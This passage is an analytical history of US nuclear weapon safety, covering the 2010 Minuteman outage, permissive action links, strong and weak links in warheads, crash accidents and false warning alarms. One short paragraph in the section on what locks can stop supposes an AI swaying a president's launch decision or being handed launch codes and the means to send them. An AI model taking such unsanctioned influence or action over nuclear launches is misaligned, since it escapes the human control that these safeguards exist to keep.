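Within days, the Air Force suspected a part small enough to hold in one hand. The spokesman said the fault might be in the part itself, how it had been installed or how the system had queried it, the Taipei Times reported. In November, investigators concluded that a replacement circuit card, which a maintenance worker had installed about ten hours before the failure, had not been pushed all the way into its slot. The gap was an eighth of an inch according to the Associated Press' *Margin for error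 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, but a sixteenth according to VICE News.

The same thing had happened twice in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations made then. One was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing any of them, to see whether one was sticking up. The investigators thought this might have prevented the 2010 failure.

### Could the crews have canceled a launch?

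Blair argued in Time that the crews had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorized launch. A rogue crew might have sent a launch vote moments before the failure, or a hacker might have reached the missiles through their radio receivers during it. The missiles would then have launched after a delay of about 30 minutes, during which the crews could not have sent an inhibit command. Security teams could have blocked a launch by inserting a pin at each silo, but they could not have reached all 50 in time. Blair called this a remote, worst-case scenario.

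The Air Force said there was never any danger of an unauthorized launch and that crews had several other safety, security and control systems available throughout the outage. Pentagon officials also said the missiles could not have launched accidentally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010).

The officials' position on an accidental launch was well supported, because the fault jammed the network, and a jam does not supply an enable code or a launch vote. An unauthorized launch would also have needed a valid code, along with very lucky timing or inside knowledge of the failure. Blair noted that unauthorized people can get codes. In 1993, some had access to a book of unlock codes on an airborne command post. But the jam would probably have blocked a false vote sent through the cables, so the remaining possibilities are Blair's scenarios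 of a vote sent just before the failure or a command sent by radio.

Blair's argument about the power to cancel a launch is stronger than the Air Force's. The Air Force did not explain in its statements how a crew could have sent an inhibit command through a jammed network. An aircraft could still have launched the missiles, which supports the Air Force's claim that it never lost the ability to fire them but doesn't show that it could have stopped a launch. If the crews had no other way to send an inhibit command, the failure lasted longer than the delay meant to give them time to send one.

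Another officer quoted by Wiese says there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". The 2010 failure does not disprove this for launching, because the aircraft provided a backup. But one loose card seems to have left all five control centers unable to cancel a launch. This was a common-cause failure, since the five crews were separate but depended on the same network.

President Obama ordered a further investigation into whether hackers could launch American nuclear weapons. The resulting 88-page report is classified, and accounts of its findings conflict. Blair, citing officials involved in the investigation, wrote that hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems through internet connections at the silos. Robert Morris, a retired colonel who helped write the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean".

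### What will change with Sentinel

The Sentinel missile, which will replace Minuteman, will have a new launch control system. Two-officer crews will stay on duty around the clock, and fiber-optic cables will connect their underground centers to new silos, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *LGM-35A Sentinel* (2026). The Air Force expects the first missiles to be ready in the early 2030s, so the Minuteman network will remain in use for years.

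Each of the three missile bases will have eight launch control centers instead of 15, plus a command center on the base itself. The biggest change for safety may be to the network. Each base now has three separate networks, one for each squadron of 50 missiles. An Air Force officer told The Electric in *Sentinel work continuing; officials considering local impact* (2026) that Sentinel will have one network for the whole base, so that crews anywhere in the missile field can see and operate the system.

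This could make it easier to cancel a launch, because more crews could notice a false vote and respond to it. It could also let a fault spread further. In 2010 the trouble stopped at one squadron, but a similar jam on a shared network might affect all 150 of a base's missiles unless the designers divide the network into sections that work independently. Fiber-optic cables carry far more data than the old copper ones, but the extra capacity would not necessarily stop a faulty center from disrupting the others.

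Greater connectivity also worries people who study cyberattacks. A 2017 Pentagon report, quoted by VICE News, advised against making new nuclear systems "networked by default", because connections give attackers more ways in. Peter Sturdivant, who directs the missile infrastructure work, told The Electric that cybersecurity "could be a real hazard" but that the system would be state of the art. In its public descriptions of Sentinel, the Air Force does not say how many votes a launch needs, whether a single vote will still take effect after a delay, or how other crews could cancel it.

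## Permissive action links

Minuteman crews cannot enable their missiles without a code from outside the control center. Many nuclear weapons have a similar protection in the weapon itself, called a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. American engineers developed it around 1960, mainly for weapons stationed in Europe, to guard against unauthorized use more than malfunctions.

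### How the lock works

A nuclear weapon cannot explode as designed until its arming circuits are complete. A PAL interrupts them until someone enters the code. The soldiers guarding the weapon don't have the code. A higher headquarters keeps it and sends it only when releasing the weapon for use, so a thief or a rogue officer could hold the weapon without being able to arm it.

Later PALs also limit the number of wrong codes that can be entered. If a code has d digits and the lock allows n different guesses, the chance of guessing it is n/10^d. With ten guesses, that is one in 1,000 for a four-digit code, like those on the early electrical PALs, and one in 100,000 for a six-digit code. The newest type uses 12 digits, which lowers the chance to one in 100 billion. The Minuteman decoder of 1961 had no such limit, so a persistent stream of random pulses would eventually have matched its code.

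Some PALs accept several codes. The lock on the warhead for Lance, a short-range missile, had six codes, any of which could allow arming. Headquarters could presumably use these codes to release one group of weapons while leaving others locked.

### Why Kennedy ordered locks for Europe

By 1961 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and allied troops were about to be trained to use them. That October, Sandia, which engineers much of the non-nuclear machinery in American weapons, recommended coded controls and a two-person rule. The National Security Archive (2022) has published Sandia's report. Sandia's engineers first called the new device a "Prescribed Permission Link". The later name, "permissive action link", reportedly sounded less restrictive to the military, which feared that a lock might jam in a crisis.

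President Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements with the allies complied with American law. He and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive.

In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the options in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). A lock might stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, or prevent American or allied forces from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or battle. It might also make a seized weapon useless, but Wiesner warned that the available equipment could not fully achieve this. He priced five programs. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only the most urgent allied weapons. The most expensive, which Kennedy chose on June 6, cost $23.4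 million and covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those of American units.

In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) argued that PALs addressed the physical capture of weapons and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Bellovin is right that allies and capture were central concerns, but Wiesner also expected the locks to deter the troops holding the weapons. Kennedy's order applied to American as well as allied troops in Europe, but not to missiles in the United States.

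Wiesner also pointed out that the military could keep the combination at any level of command. If necessary, it could give the combination to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready to use as it had been without a lock. The protection therefore depends on who holds the combination as much as on the hardware.

### From combination locks to electronics

The early locks were crude. On some bombs, a mechanical combination lock covered the socket for a plug needed to arm the weapon. Later versions used five numbers, so that two people could each know only part of the combination. Bombs and longer-range missile warheads that could take better equipment got an electromechanical lock, which had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Wiesner's program had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon.

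Wiesner thought this equipment was good enough for a crash program, but he wanted every new weapon to have an electronic lock built into its electronics. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave the European program top priority.

Progress was still slow. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that various short-range weapons had no PALs, and installing them took another two years. The last purely mechanical locks stayed in service until 1987. By 2004 every American PAL worked with a computerized code management system that lets authorized teams change codes more easily.

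### A lock on the weapon or on the missile

People often use "PAL" for any nuclear code, including the Minuteman enable code. The official definition contributes to this broad usage because it covers devices that prevent "arming and/or launching" and can include equipment outside the weapon. But the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) treats a warhead's PAL separately from the coded systems in missiles and aircraft. The difference matters in an accident because each lock blocks a different step.

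| Lock | Where it is | What it blocks without the code |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | In or attached to the weapon | Arming the bomb or warhead |
| Minuteman enable system | In the launch system | The missile accepting a launch command |
| Bomber coded switch | In the aircraft | Preparing its bombs or cruise missiles for arming |
| Submarine code system | On the submarine | The crew launching its missiles |

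A code controller quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling a Minuteman missile to cocking a pistol. Enabling the missile does not arm its warhead.

Bombers have used both kinds of lock. According to Blair, the PALs on their bombs protected them in storage. When crews loaded the bombs onto aircraft on alert, they set these PALs to zero, which left a coded switch in the cockpit as the only lock.

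A coded device can also protect the rocket itself. In the 1980s the Army planned computerized launch exercises for the Pershing II, a nuclear missile based in Europe, in which the countdown would stop one second before takeoff. William Stevens, a safety official at Sandia, thought the exercises risked a deliberate unauthorized launch and formally dissented. An Army captain found a solution, a safety device on the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal to operate. Unlike a PAL in the warhead, such a device would probably also have helped if a fault had kept the countdown running.

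### Was the Minuteman code eight zeros?

Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that the Minuteman enable code was 00000000 when he served as a launch officer in the early to mid-1970s. Crews had to check that nobody had accidentally dialed any other digit. Blair said Strategic Air Command chose the zeros because it worried more about the locks delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorized one. Robert McNamara, who believed he had put working locks on the missiles when he was defense secretary, told Blair he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

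After press coverage of the story in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about it. The military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). It added that enabling and launching are separate processes with codes that are not stored in the control centers (Commonplace Facts, 2020). But that describes the procedure since 1977, and Blair's claim was about earlier years.

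Blair (2015) responded with the Air Force's own documents. In a 1973 technical manual, the enable panel had eight small numbered dials, which crews were to keep at 00000000 "under normal conditions". To enable the missiles in wartime, a crew member turned a switch by 45 degrees. The launch checklist had no step for entering a code. The 1978 edition added this step, after Strategic Air Command replaced the panels.

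Blair is right on the main point, that before 1977 a crew could enable its missiles without a secret code from outside the control center. The strongest evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. Its historians wrote that the command needed to end each center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the center, so the code must have been kept there.

It is less certain that the zeros themselves were the code. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to a second panel, which sent the enable command. The equipment might have stored a different code and released it when the dials were set to zero, in which case the Air Force's denial could be literally true. The denial could also be true because nobody has ever enabled the missiles for a nuclear attack. Neither explanation contradicts the evidence that crews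 already had everything they needed.

Other parts of the story have weaker support. A 1973 manual cannot confirm the suggestion in some news reports that the dials had been at zero since 1962. Blair also accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive, but that directive covered weapons in NATO commands. In August 1963, officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put PALs on Minuteman, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

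Blair's explanation of the 1977 change also shifted. In 2004 he emphasized his own campaign, including a 1977 article he co-wrote about the threat of terrorists seizing control of missiles. In 2015 he emphasized the plan to let one officer sleep on duty, which the official history supports. Nuclear Companion reports that this plan cut the number of Minuteman crew members by a third.

Even with the code set to zeros, an immediate launch needed two officers in each of two control centers. The lack of a secret code would have mattered most if several officers had conspired or intruders had captured a center. It would have mattered much less in an electrical accident, because random noise is no more likely to match a known code than a secret one, unless the equipment transmitted a string of zeros, which a dead circuit might imitate. The manual's term "secure code" suggests that it did not.

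By 1988, crews had to dial a 16-digit enable code, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers*. Crews receive the code in the launch order, so the command posts that prepare the order must also have access to it. The article's claim that only the president or a successor possessed the code therefore probably overstates the president's personal control.

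### Submarines and other countries

The US Navy long preferred a different arrangement for many of its nuclear weapons, in which a local commander kept a removable part and would install it only after a decision to fire. Stevens wrote in his history of Sandia's safety work that such a procedure was "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would have made them less ready to launch. Until the Navy finished fitting coded controls in 1997, it relied on requiring several officers to act together. But a safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile found that one crew member with technical knowledge could have caused an unauthorized launch, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. Crews today need a code from the launch order to open a safe that holds a key required for firing.

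British missile submarines, by most public accounts, have no lock that requires a code from shore. Each carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. A code held only in London could be lost in the same attack, leaving the submarine unable to retaliate. Without such a lock, Britain depends more heavily on its crews' discipline and on the need for several people to cooperate to launch.

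The United States has sometimes helped other countries develop code locks, believing that it would be safer if they had them. In the 1970s French scientists described their work to American colleagues, who helped without handing over designs by telling them when their approach was wrong. In 1971 the United States also offered its technology to the Soviet Union, which developed a similar system. According to Blair, some American generals could decide on a launch in certain emergencies, but Soviet leaders refused to give lower commanders that power. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory but could not readily use them, because Russia controlled the codes and the command system.

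China asked for American help with PALs in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American weapon design. China and India have traditionally kept most warheads apart from their missiles. This is a strong protection against an accidental nuclear launch, but it doesn't suit a submarine on patrol or a missile that must launch within minutes. Neither country has published enough to show which code locks it uses on such weapons.

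Pakistan worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. The United States decided that it could not legally provide the locks in any case. It spent about $100 million between 2001 and 2007 on other security help, such as training and detection equipment. American officials believed that Pakistan had developed its own version of a PAL, but outsiders cannot check how well it works or whether every weapon has one.

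### What a PAL can and cannot stop

A PAL is most useful when someone has the weapon but not the code. War on the Rocks says it mainly protects weapons in transit and storage, and warns that the danger of unauthorized use grows once a limited nuclear strike has begun. This is plausible because commanders preparing for further strikes may already have released codes to the people holding the weapons.

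A permissive action link also cannot detect a mistaken order, since an order based on a false warning contains the right codes. An AI that influenced the president's decision would not need to defeat any lock. An AI that could only recommend a launch would still depend on people to release the codes. If a government gave it the codes and the means to send them, the locks would no longer stop it.

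How well a lock protects against an electrical fault depends on where it is. A missile's enable system can help prevent a launch, but a PAL in the warhead would not stop the rocket from launching. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. It carried no nuclear warhead, but the National Security Archive notes that such an incident could start a wider conflict.

A locked PAL may also block some stray current inside a weapon, but its designers did not intend it as the main barrier. Strong and weak links provide most of the protection against lightning, fire and short circuits, and they have to work even when the PAL is unlocked. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets separate standards for preventing deliberate and inadvertent arming or launch, and defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility rather than eliminating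 it.

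## Electrical safety inside the warhead

A nuclear weapon detonates when a strong electrical pulse fires the detonators in its conventional explosives, which then compress the nuclear material. After several accidents in the 1960s, American engineers redesigned the switches and barriers that keep stray current away from the detonators.

### The Goldsboro crash

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a fuel leak in its right wing. Five of the eight crew members survived and reported that the bombs' switches were all set to "safe" when they bailed out.

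To arm one of these bombs, the crew had to pull out its safing pins with a cord from the cockpit and operate an electrical arm/safe switch. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out the pins. When Sandia and other investigators took the bombs apart, they found that in the first one a generator had started, pressure switches had closed as the bomb fell, a timer had run to the end, both the low-voltage and high-voltage batteries had fired, and the parachute had opened (Bickelman, 1961, *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*). According to a 1987 Sandia review quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), a crush switch sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground. The signal got no further because the arm/safe switch was still on "safe".

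The second bomb's parachute did not open, so it hit the ground before its timer finished, and its high-voltage battery never fired. Its arm/safe switch read "arm", but the impact had wrecked the switch, and Bickelman concluded that its electrical contacts had never moved to the armed position.

In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He judged this type of bomb not safe enough for airborne alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Bickelman had reported that the safety features of both bombs behaved normally. He and Jones agreed that the switch had prevented an explosion, but Jones did not think one such switch was enough.

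Jones had the better argument, because the same kind of switch had failed elsewhere. Wellerstein quotes a Sandia film that mentions 30-some incidents in which the switch operated by accident. In 1963 Defense Secretary McNamara said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. This was a fair description of the danger, since a short circuit could have supplied the voltage to turn the switch.

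The 1987 review also states that the second bomb's conventional explosives detonated on impact, but the physical evidence against this is more convincing. Bickelman reported that the condition and position of the buried parts showed no such detonation. People at the site had first assumed there was one because the bomb left a crater.

In January 1958, three years before the B-52 crashed, an Air Force officer put the chance of a nuclear detonation at one in 500 if a bomb fell with its pins removed, according to a memo quoted by the nuclear weapons researcher Hans Kristensen. A modification to remove the cords was already under way at the time of the crash, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Afterwards, the military withdrew bombs of this type from deployment until they had been modified.

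### The falling warhead near Vale

On December 5, 1964, two airmen went to a Minuteman silo near Vale, South Dakota, to repair a security alarm. They tested it by removing a fuse, putting it back and listening for a relay to click. They had no fuse puller, so one of them pried the fuse out with a screwdriver, according to *Minuteman IB Broken Arrow*, which draws on the Air Force's accident report. He heard no click and tried again. On the third attempt, there was a loud explosion in the silo.

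A retrorocket near the top of the missile had fired. In flight, retrorockets push the used third stage away from the re-entry vehicle, the shell that carries the warhead. The blast knocked the re-entry vehicle off the missile, and it fell about 75 feet to the silo floor with a 1.2-megaton warhead inside.

Current had presumably flowed from the alarm circuit to the retrorocket's igniter. Nobody had sent an enable or launch command, and the missile's main motors did not ignite. But the retrorocket could evidently fire without those commands.

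The warhead did not detonate either. Petersen (1965) reported in *Report of Minuteman Accident Involving a Mk 11 Re-entry Vehicle* that the warhead had been in a safe condition before the accident and that there was no reason to suspect any of its electrical parts had operated. The fall tore away its power supplies, which left it electrically inert.

The recovery was still dangerous. The team planned to lift the re-entry vehicle out in a nylon cargo net, and the rocket engineers feared that static electricity would build up in the cold, dry air and cause a spark. The team attached a high-resistance grounding cable so any charge could drain slowly. Petersen wrote that, given the warhead's condition, a badly handled recovery "could have had serious consequences".

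### Why stray voltage was so dangerous

Early American bombs were much less vulnerable to a short circuit because crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material inside the weapon. This made weapons quicker to use, but left only switches and similar components to keep electrical energy away from the detonators.

Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, explains that small motors turned many of these switches when they received 28 volts from the aircraft. The crew was supposed to supply that voltage by operating a control, but a crossed wire could supply it too. So could a crew member who bumped the control or played with it out of boredom.

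Engineers could not rule out such faults by studying the wiring diagram, because a crushed or burning weapon no longer matches its diagram. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes an attempt to find by computer every way a weapon's circuits could fail. To avoid secrecy rules, the engineers disguised the circuit as the wiring of an electric stove and called the project HOTPOINT. Even this simplified system had far too many failure paths to examine.

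Fire was a particular problem because the plastic that insulates a circuit board's wires can turn into char, which conducts electricity. Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia tested several of these plastics. For all of them, the engineers found a range of temperatures and heating times in which they would expect short circuits.

Large currents could do similar damage. In one test, a current surge charred the plastic on a circuit board and spattered metal across it, connecting circuits that the designers had kept apart. The board came from a weapon that had just entered production. Sandia's managers urged the government to halt production and recall the five or so finished units, and engineers added fuses to those units and later ones.

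### The campaign for safer weapons

In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, destroying all four of its bombs. Sandia then set up a safety department under Stevens to find a new approach to weapon design. By 1970 his engineers had presented one to the Department of Defense.

They also collected burned circuit boards and damaged switches to show officials. According to the National Security Archive, this "Burned-Board Briefing" angered some defense officials, who took it as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon should be modified or retired. Stevens called the response "mostly delaying actions".

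The one good argument against such changes was that every switch that blocks stray current can also jam and block a real firing signal, so a safer weapon may be less reliable. Opponents also made the much weaker argument that no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Blair mentions a document listing at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. If each incident had been a full test of a weapon's safety, with the same chance p of a detonation, the chance of seeing no detonations would be (1 − p)^1200, which is 5% when p is about one in 400. The record would therefore be reasonable evidence against a risk much higher than that, but it could not show that the risk was one in a million. Only 32 of the events were serious accidents, so the actual evidence is even weaker.

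In the mid-1970s, a formal review could not determine how unsafe existing weapons were in an accident. Senior officials decided to do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually as new weapons replaced old ones. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and identified four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but by 1990 only half of the stockpile had the new safety features.

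Crews did not always use the new features. The first weapon to have them was a version of the B61 bomb, but the F-4 fighters that carried it in Europe could not send the signal to open its strong link in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal on the ground, as late as possible. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link when loading the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert without one of the bomb's two protections against accidental detonation.

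### Barriers inside a modern warhead

The new approach starts with isolation, which means enclosing the detonators and the components that fire them in a metal barrier. The barrier acts as a Faraday cage, so electricity from a lightning strike, for example, flows around the outside and does not reach the interior.

Strong links let the real firing energy through the barrier. A steady 28 volts cannot open a strong link, which responds instead to a pattern that engineers call a unique signal. Hoover, in *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, describes the signal's purpose as unambiguously communicating the intent to detonate.

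If a strong link receives the wrong pattern, it locks permanently in the safe position. If the Minuteman decoder of 1961 had locked in this way after its first wrong bit, the chance of noise opening it would have been only 1 in 262,144, however long the noise lasted. The weapon also does not store the unique signal until someone deliberately arms it, so before then an internal fault cannot release a stored copy.

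Sandia Lab News (2013) compares the two strong links in one missile warhead to the doors of a vault. Each link opens a shutter when it receives its own unique signal. One shutter is electrical and the other is magnetic, so the same fault is less likely to defeat both.

Weak links are components that the weapon needs in order to detonate. They mainly protect against fire, since no barrier can survive every fire. Weak links for fire contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barriers and strong links fail, and once it melts, the weapon cannot work. The weak link must fail first, because a fire that destroyed a strong link but left the weak link intact could open a path to the detonators. Other weak links fail when something crushes the weapon.

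Missile warheads also have a flight sensor. In the warhead that Sandia Lab News describes, an accelerometer closes several circuits during the boost phase, but only if the missile performs as it should.

A sensor like this can distinguish a launch from a fall by measuring how long the acceleration lasts. An object that falls 75 feet (about 23 meters) hits the ground at √(2 × 9.8 × 23), or roughly 21 meters per second. The impact is violent but brief, and it changes the object's speed by about 21 meters per second if the object does not bounce. If a sensor required five times the acceleration of gravity for ten seconds, the speed would have to change by 5 × 9.8 × 10, or 490 meters per second, far more than the fall could produce. The real thresholds may be quite different, but the principle is the same.

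Flight sensors protect bombs less, because an accidental drop is much like a deliberate one, which is why the pressure switches at Goldsboro closed.

The military did not welcome the sensors at first. When Sandia proposed them for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that an extra switch would make the warheads less reliable. Air Force officers were offended that Sandia's staff called the devices "goofproofers".

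### Following a stray current

Suppose a short circuit in a silo puts 28 volts on a cable leading to a missile warhead. In many older weapons, that voltage on the wrong wire could have turned the arm/safe switch. In a modern warhead, the flight sensor's circuits are open because it has not detected a launch, so the current stops there.

A fire could char some insulation and let current bypass the sensor. The current would then reach the first strong link as either a steady voltage or irregular pulses from wires touching each other. A steady voltage does not open the strong link, and irregular pulses would almost certainly lock it. If the fire or a falling object damages this link so badly that current gets past it, the second strong link still needs a different signal to open.

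If the fire becomes hot enough to damage the metal barrier, the weak link should already have melted. Even without a weak link, 28 volts would not fire the detonators directly. Some component would first have to convert it to a much higher voltage.

A fire or impact could also set off the conventional explosives without any electrical current. American weapons must therefore be "one-point safe", meaning that if the explosives detonate from a single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be less than one in a million. Such an accident can still scatter plutonium. In 1966, after a bomber and a refueling aircraft collided over Palomares, Spain, the explosives in two bombs detonated on impact, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

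These barriers would be much less useful if a fault caused equipment outside the warhead to send the correct signals, since the strong links would accept them. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, recommends against storing in advance the information that indicates human intent. A person then has to supply it, and there is no stored copy that an electrical fault could transmit.

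### The one-in-a-billion requirement

In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, issued numerical safety limits that the United States still essentially follows. Earlier requirements often gave a probability such as one in a million without stating whether it applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or over what period. If each of 10,000 weapons had a one-in-a-million chance of detonating by accident, the chance of at least one accidental detonation was about one in 100, which Walske considered politically unacceptable.

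His limits for missile warheads were:

| Situation | Maximum chance of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal conditions before launch | One in a billion per warhead over its lifetime |
| Fire, crash or other accident before launch | One in a million per warhead in each accident |
| After launch, before the final arming signal | One in 10,000 per warhead |

Bombs have the same limits as missile warheads, both in normal conditions and in accidents. In normal conditions, the limit of one in a billion per weapon allows a total risk of accidental nuclear detonation of about one in 100,000 over the lifetimes of 10,000 weapons. The accident limit assumes that the accident has already happened, so designers cannot meet it by arguing that crashes are rare.

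Nobody can prove by testing that a weapon meets these limits. Brewer explains that Sandia relies on three safety subsystems, one for normal conditions and two for accidents, each of which should fail no more than once in 1,000 times. If the subsystems fail independently, the chance that both accident subsystems fail is at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the chance that all three fail is at most one in a billion.

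Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 is difficult to demonstrate. If a subsystem fails exactly that often, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is 0.999^n, which falls to 50% after 693 tests. Brewer therefore estimates that engineers would need about 700 tests without a failure to have 50% confidence in one subsystem under one particular set of conditions. To test the one-in-a-million limit directly with the same confidence, they would need about 693,000 tests.

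Brewer therefore says that Sandia "asserts" that a weapon meets the requirements. Sandia relies on basic physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment to make this assertion. For example, Sandia has a machine that produces artificial lightning, and researchers use the results to check their computer models, according to In Compliance Magazine's *What Happens When Lightning Strikes a Nuclear Weapon?*.

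This approach is quite convincing for simple components. A weak link's material will melt at a known temperature whatever started the fire, so engineers do not have to predict every detail of an accident. Multiplying the probabilities is harder to justify, because the subsystems, like the two officers on a launch crew, may fail for a shared reason. If shared causes such as manufacturing errors account for just 1% of each accident subsystem's failures, the chance of both failing is about:

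0.01 × 0.001 + (0.99 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000011, or 11 in a million.

This is 11 times the limit, even though each subsystem still meets its own target. To reduce shared causes of failure, Brewer recommends using different materials, types of energy and design teams. A separate group at Sandia, with its own funding and managers, looks for weaknesses the designers have missed.

Stevens did not trust very small probabilities either. He wanted engineers to put components on a table, state how they would behave in an accident and invite skeptics to challenge them. He also wrote that the public should realize the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". The one-in-a-billion figure is a useful design target because engineers have to use several different barriers to meet it, but it is not a measured accident rate.

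Most of the experts at a 2012 workshop described by Weaver were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing American warheads. They worried more about cost, command and control, and security threats such as cyberattacks.

### When the barriers open as intended

These safeguards make it much less likely that an accident will cause a nuclear explosion, but accidents still happen. In 2008 a maintenance crew in Wyoming discovered that a fire had burned unnoticed in a Minuteman silo five days earlier. The fire had destroyed cables leading to the missile, but the warhead was undamaged.

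A mistaken launch is different because nothing in the warhead has to fail. If a president ordered a launch after a false warning, the crew would supply the genuine intent signal, and the missile's motors would produce the acceleration the flight sensor requires. The strong links would then let power through, and the warhead would arm as it would in a real war.

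## Faults in warning computers

A fault in a computer or telephone exchange far from any missile could lead a president to order a launch by mistake. In four false alarms between 1961 and 1983, no missile malfunctioned, but American or Soviet officers had to decide within minutes whether a nuclear attack had begun.

### November 1961: two dead lines

On November 24, 1961, Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha lost contact with the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. An officer tried to call NORAD in Colorado to find out why, but that line was dead too. No screen showed any missiles. Losing both connections at once alarmed the officers because it looked like the result of an attack rather than an ordinary fault. The Berlin crisis was also at its height, although intelligence reports showed no Soviet preparations for a strike.

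General Power, who led the command, ordered his alert bombers to prepare for takeoff. Contact resumed after just over four minutes, according to a newspaper clipping in the CIA's files, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*. The command let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and 12½ minutes after Power's first order, half of its bombers were waiting to take off. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the alert ended after an American bomber circling over Thule contacted the radar station.

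Investigators found that a single AT&T switch in Colorado had failed. The company had assured the government that the links had backup circuits, but it had never provided them. The officers were right that two independent lines would rarely fail together, but they did not know that these lines depended on the same switch.

### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing NORAD's computers appeared on its live warning display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command center. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the attack looked real because the missiles seemed to be heading for command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, as they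 would in an all-out attack.

NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. According to *Close Calls*, missile crews went on the highest alert and bombers prepared for takeoff. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown's memo, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), is probably the better evidence. He had reason to sound reassuring, but he was writing to the president in secret within two weeks of the event.

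Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed problems with the warning within a minute. Their satellites and radars were working normally, and data directly from them showed no attack. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, an emergency call among senior officials that ranks one level below the call that brings in the president. According to Brown, the participants judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

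Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the test software had moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the false alarm, but officials refused for lack of funds. Afterward, the government spent $16 million on a separate test center, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

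Before the center opened, test data entered the live system twice more, on March 5 and 6, 1980. The first time, a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, someone at a ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) explains that staff recognized the second error immediately because they knew about the test and were already connected by telephone.

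### June 1980: the random twos

The next failure did not involve a test. The official records show a more confusing set of numbers than the warnings of 220 and then 2,200 missiles described in popular accounts. This table combines Brown's memo to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) with a NORAD chronology (Budura, *3/6 June False Indications*, 1980).

| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon command center | Alternate command center, Maryland |
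|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 2,020 missiles for six seconds | None | 9,000, also briefly |
| June 3 | 2, then 200, and later 2,020 | 200, then 220 that had supposedly already hit | None |
| June 6 | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

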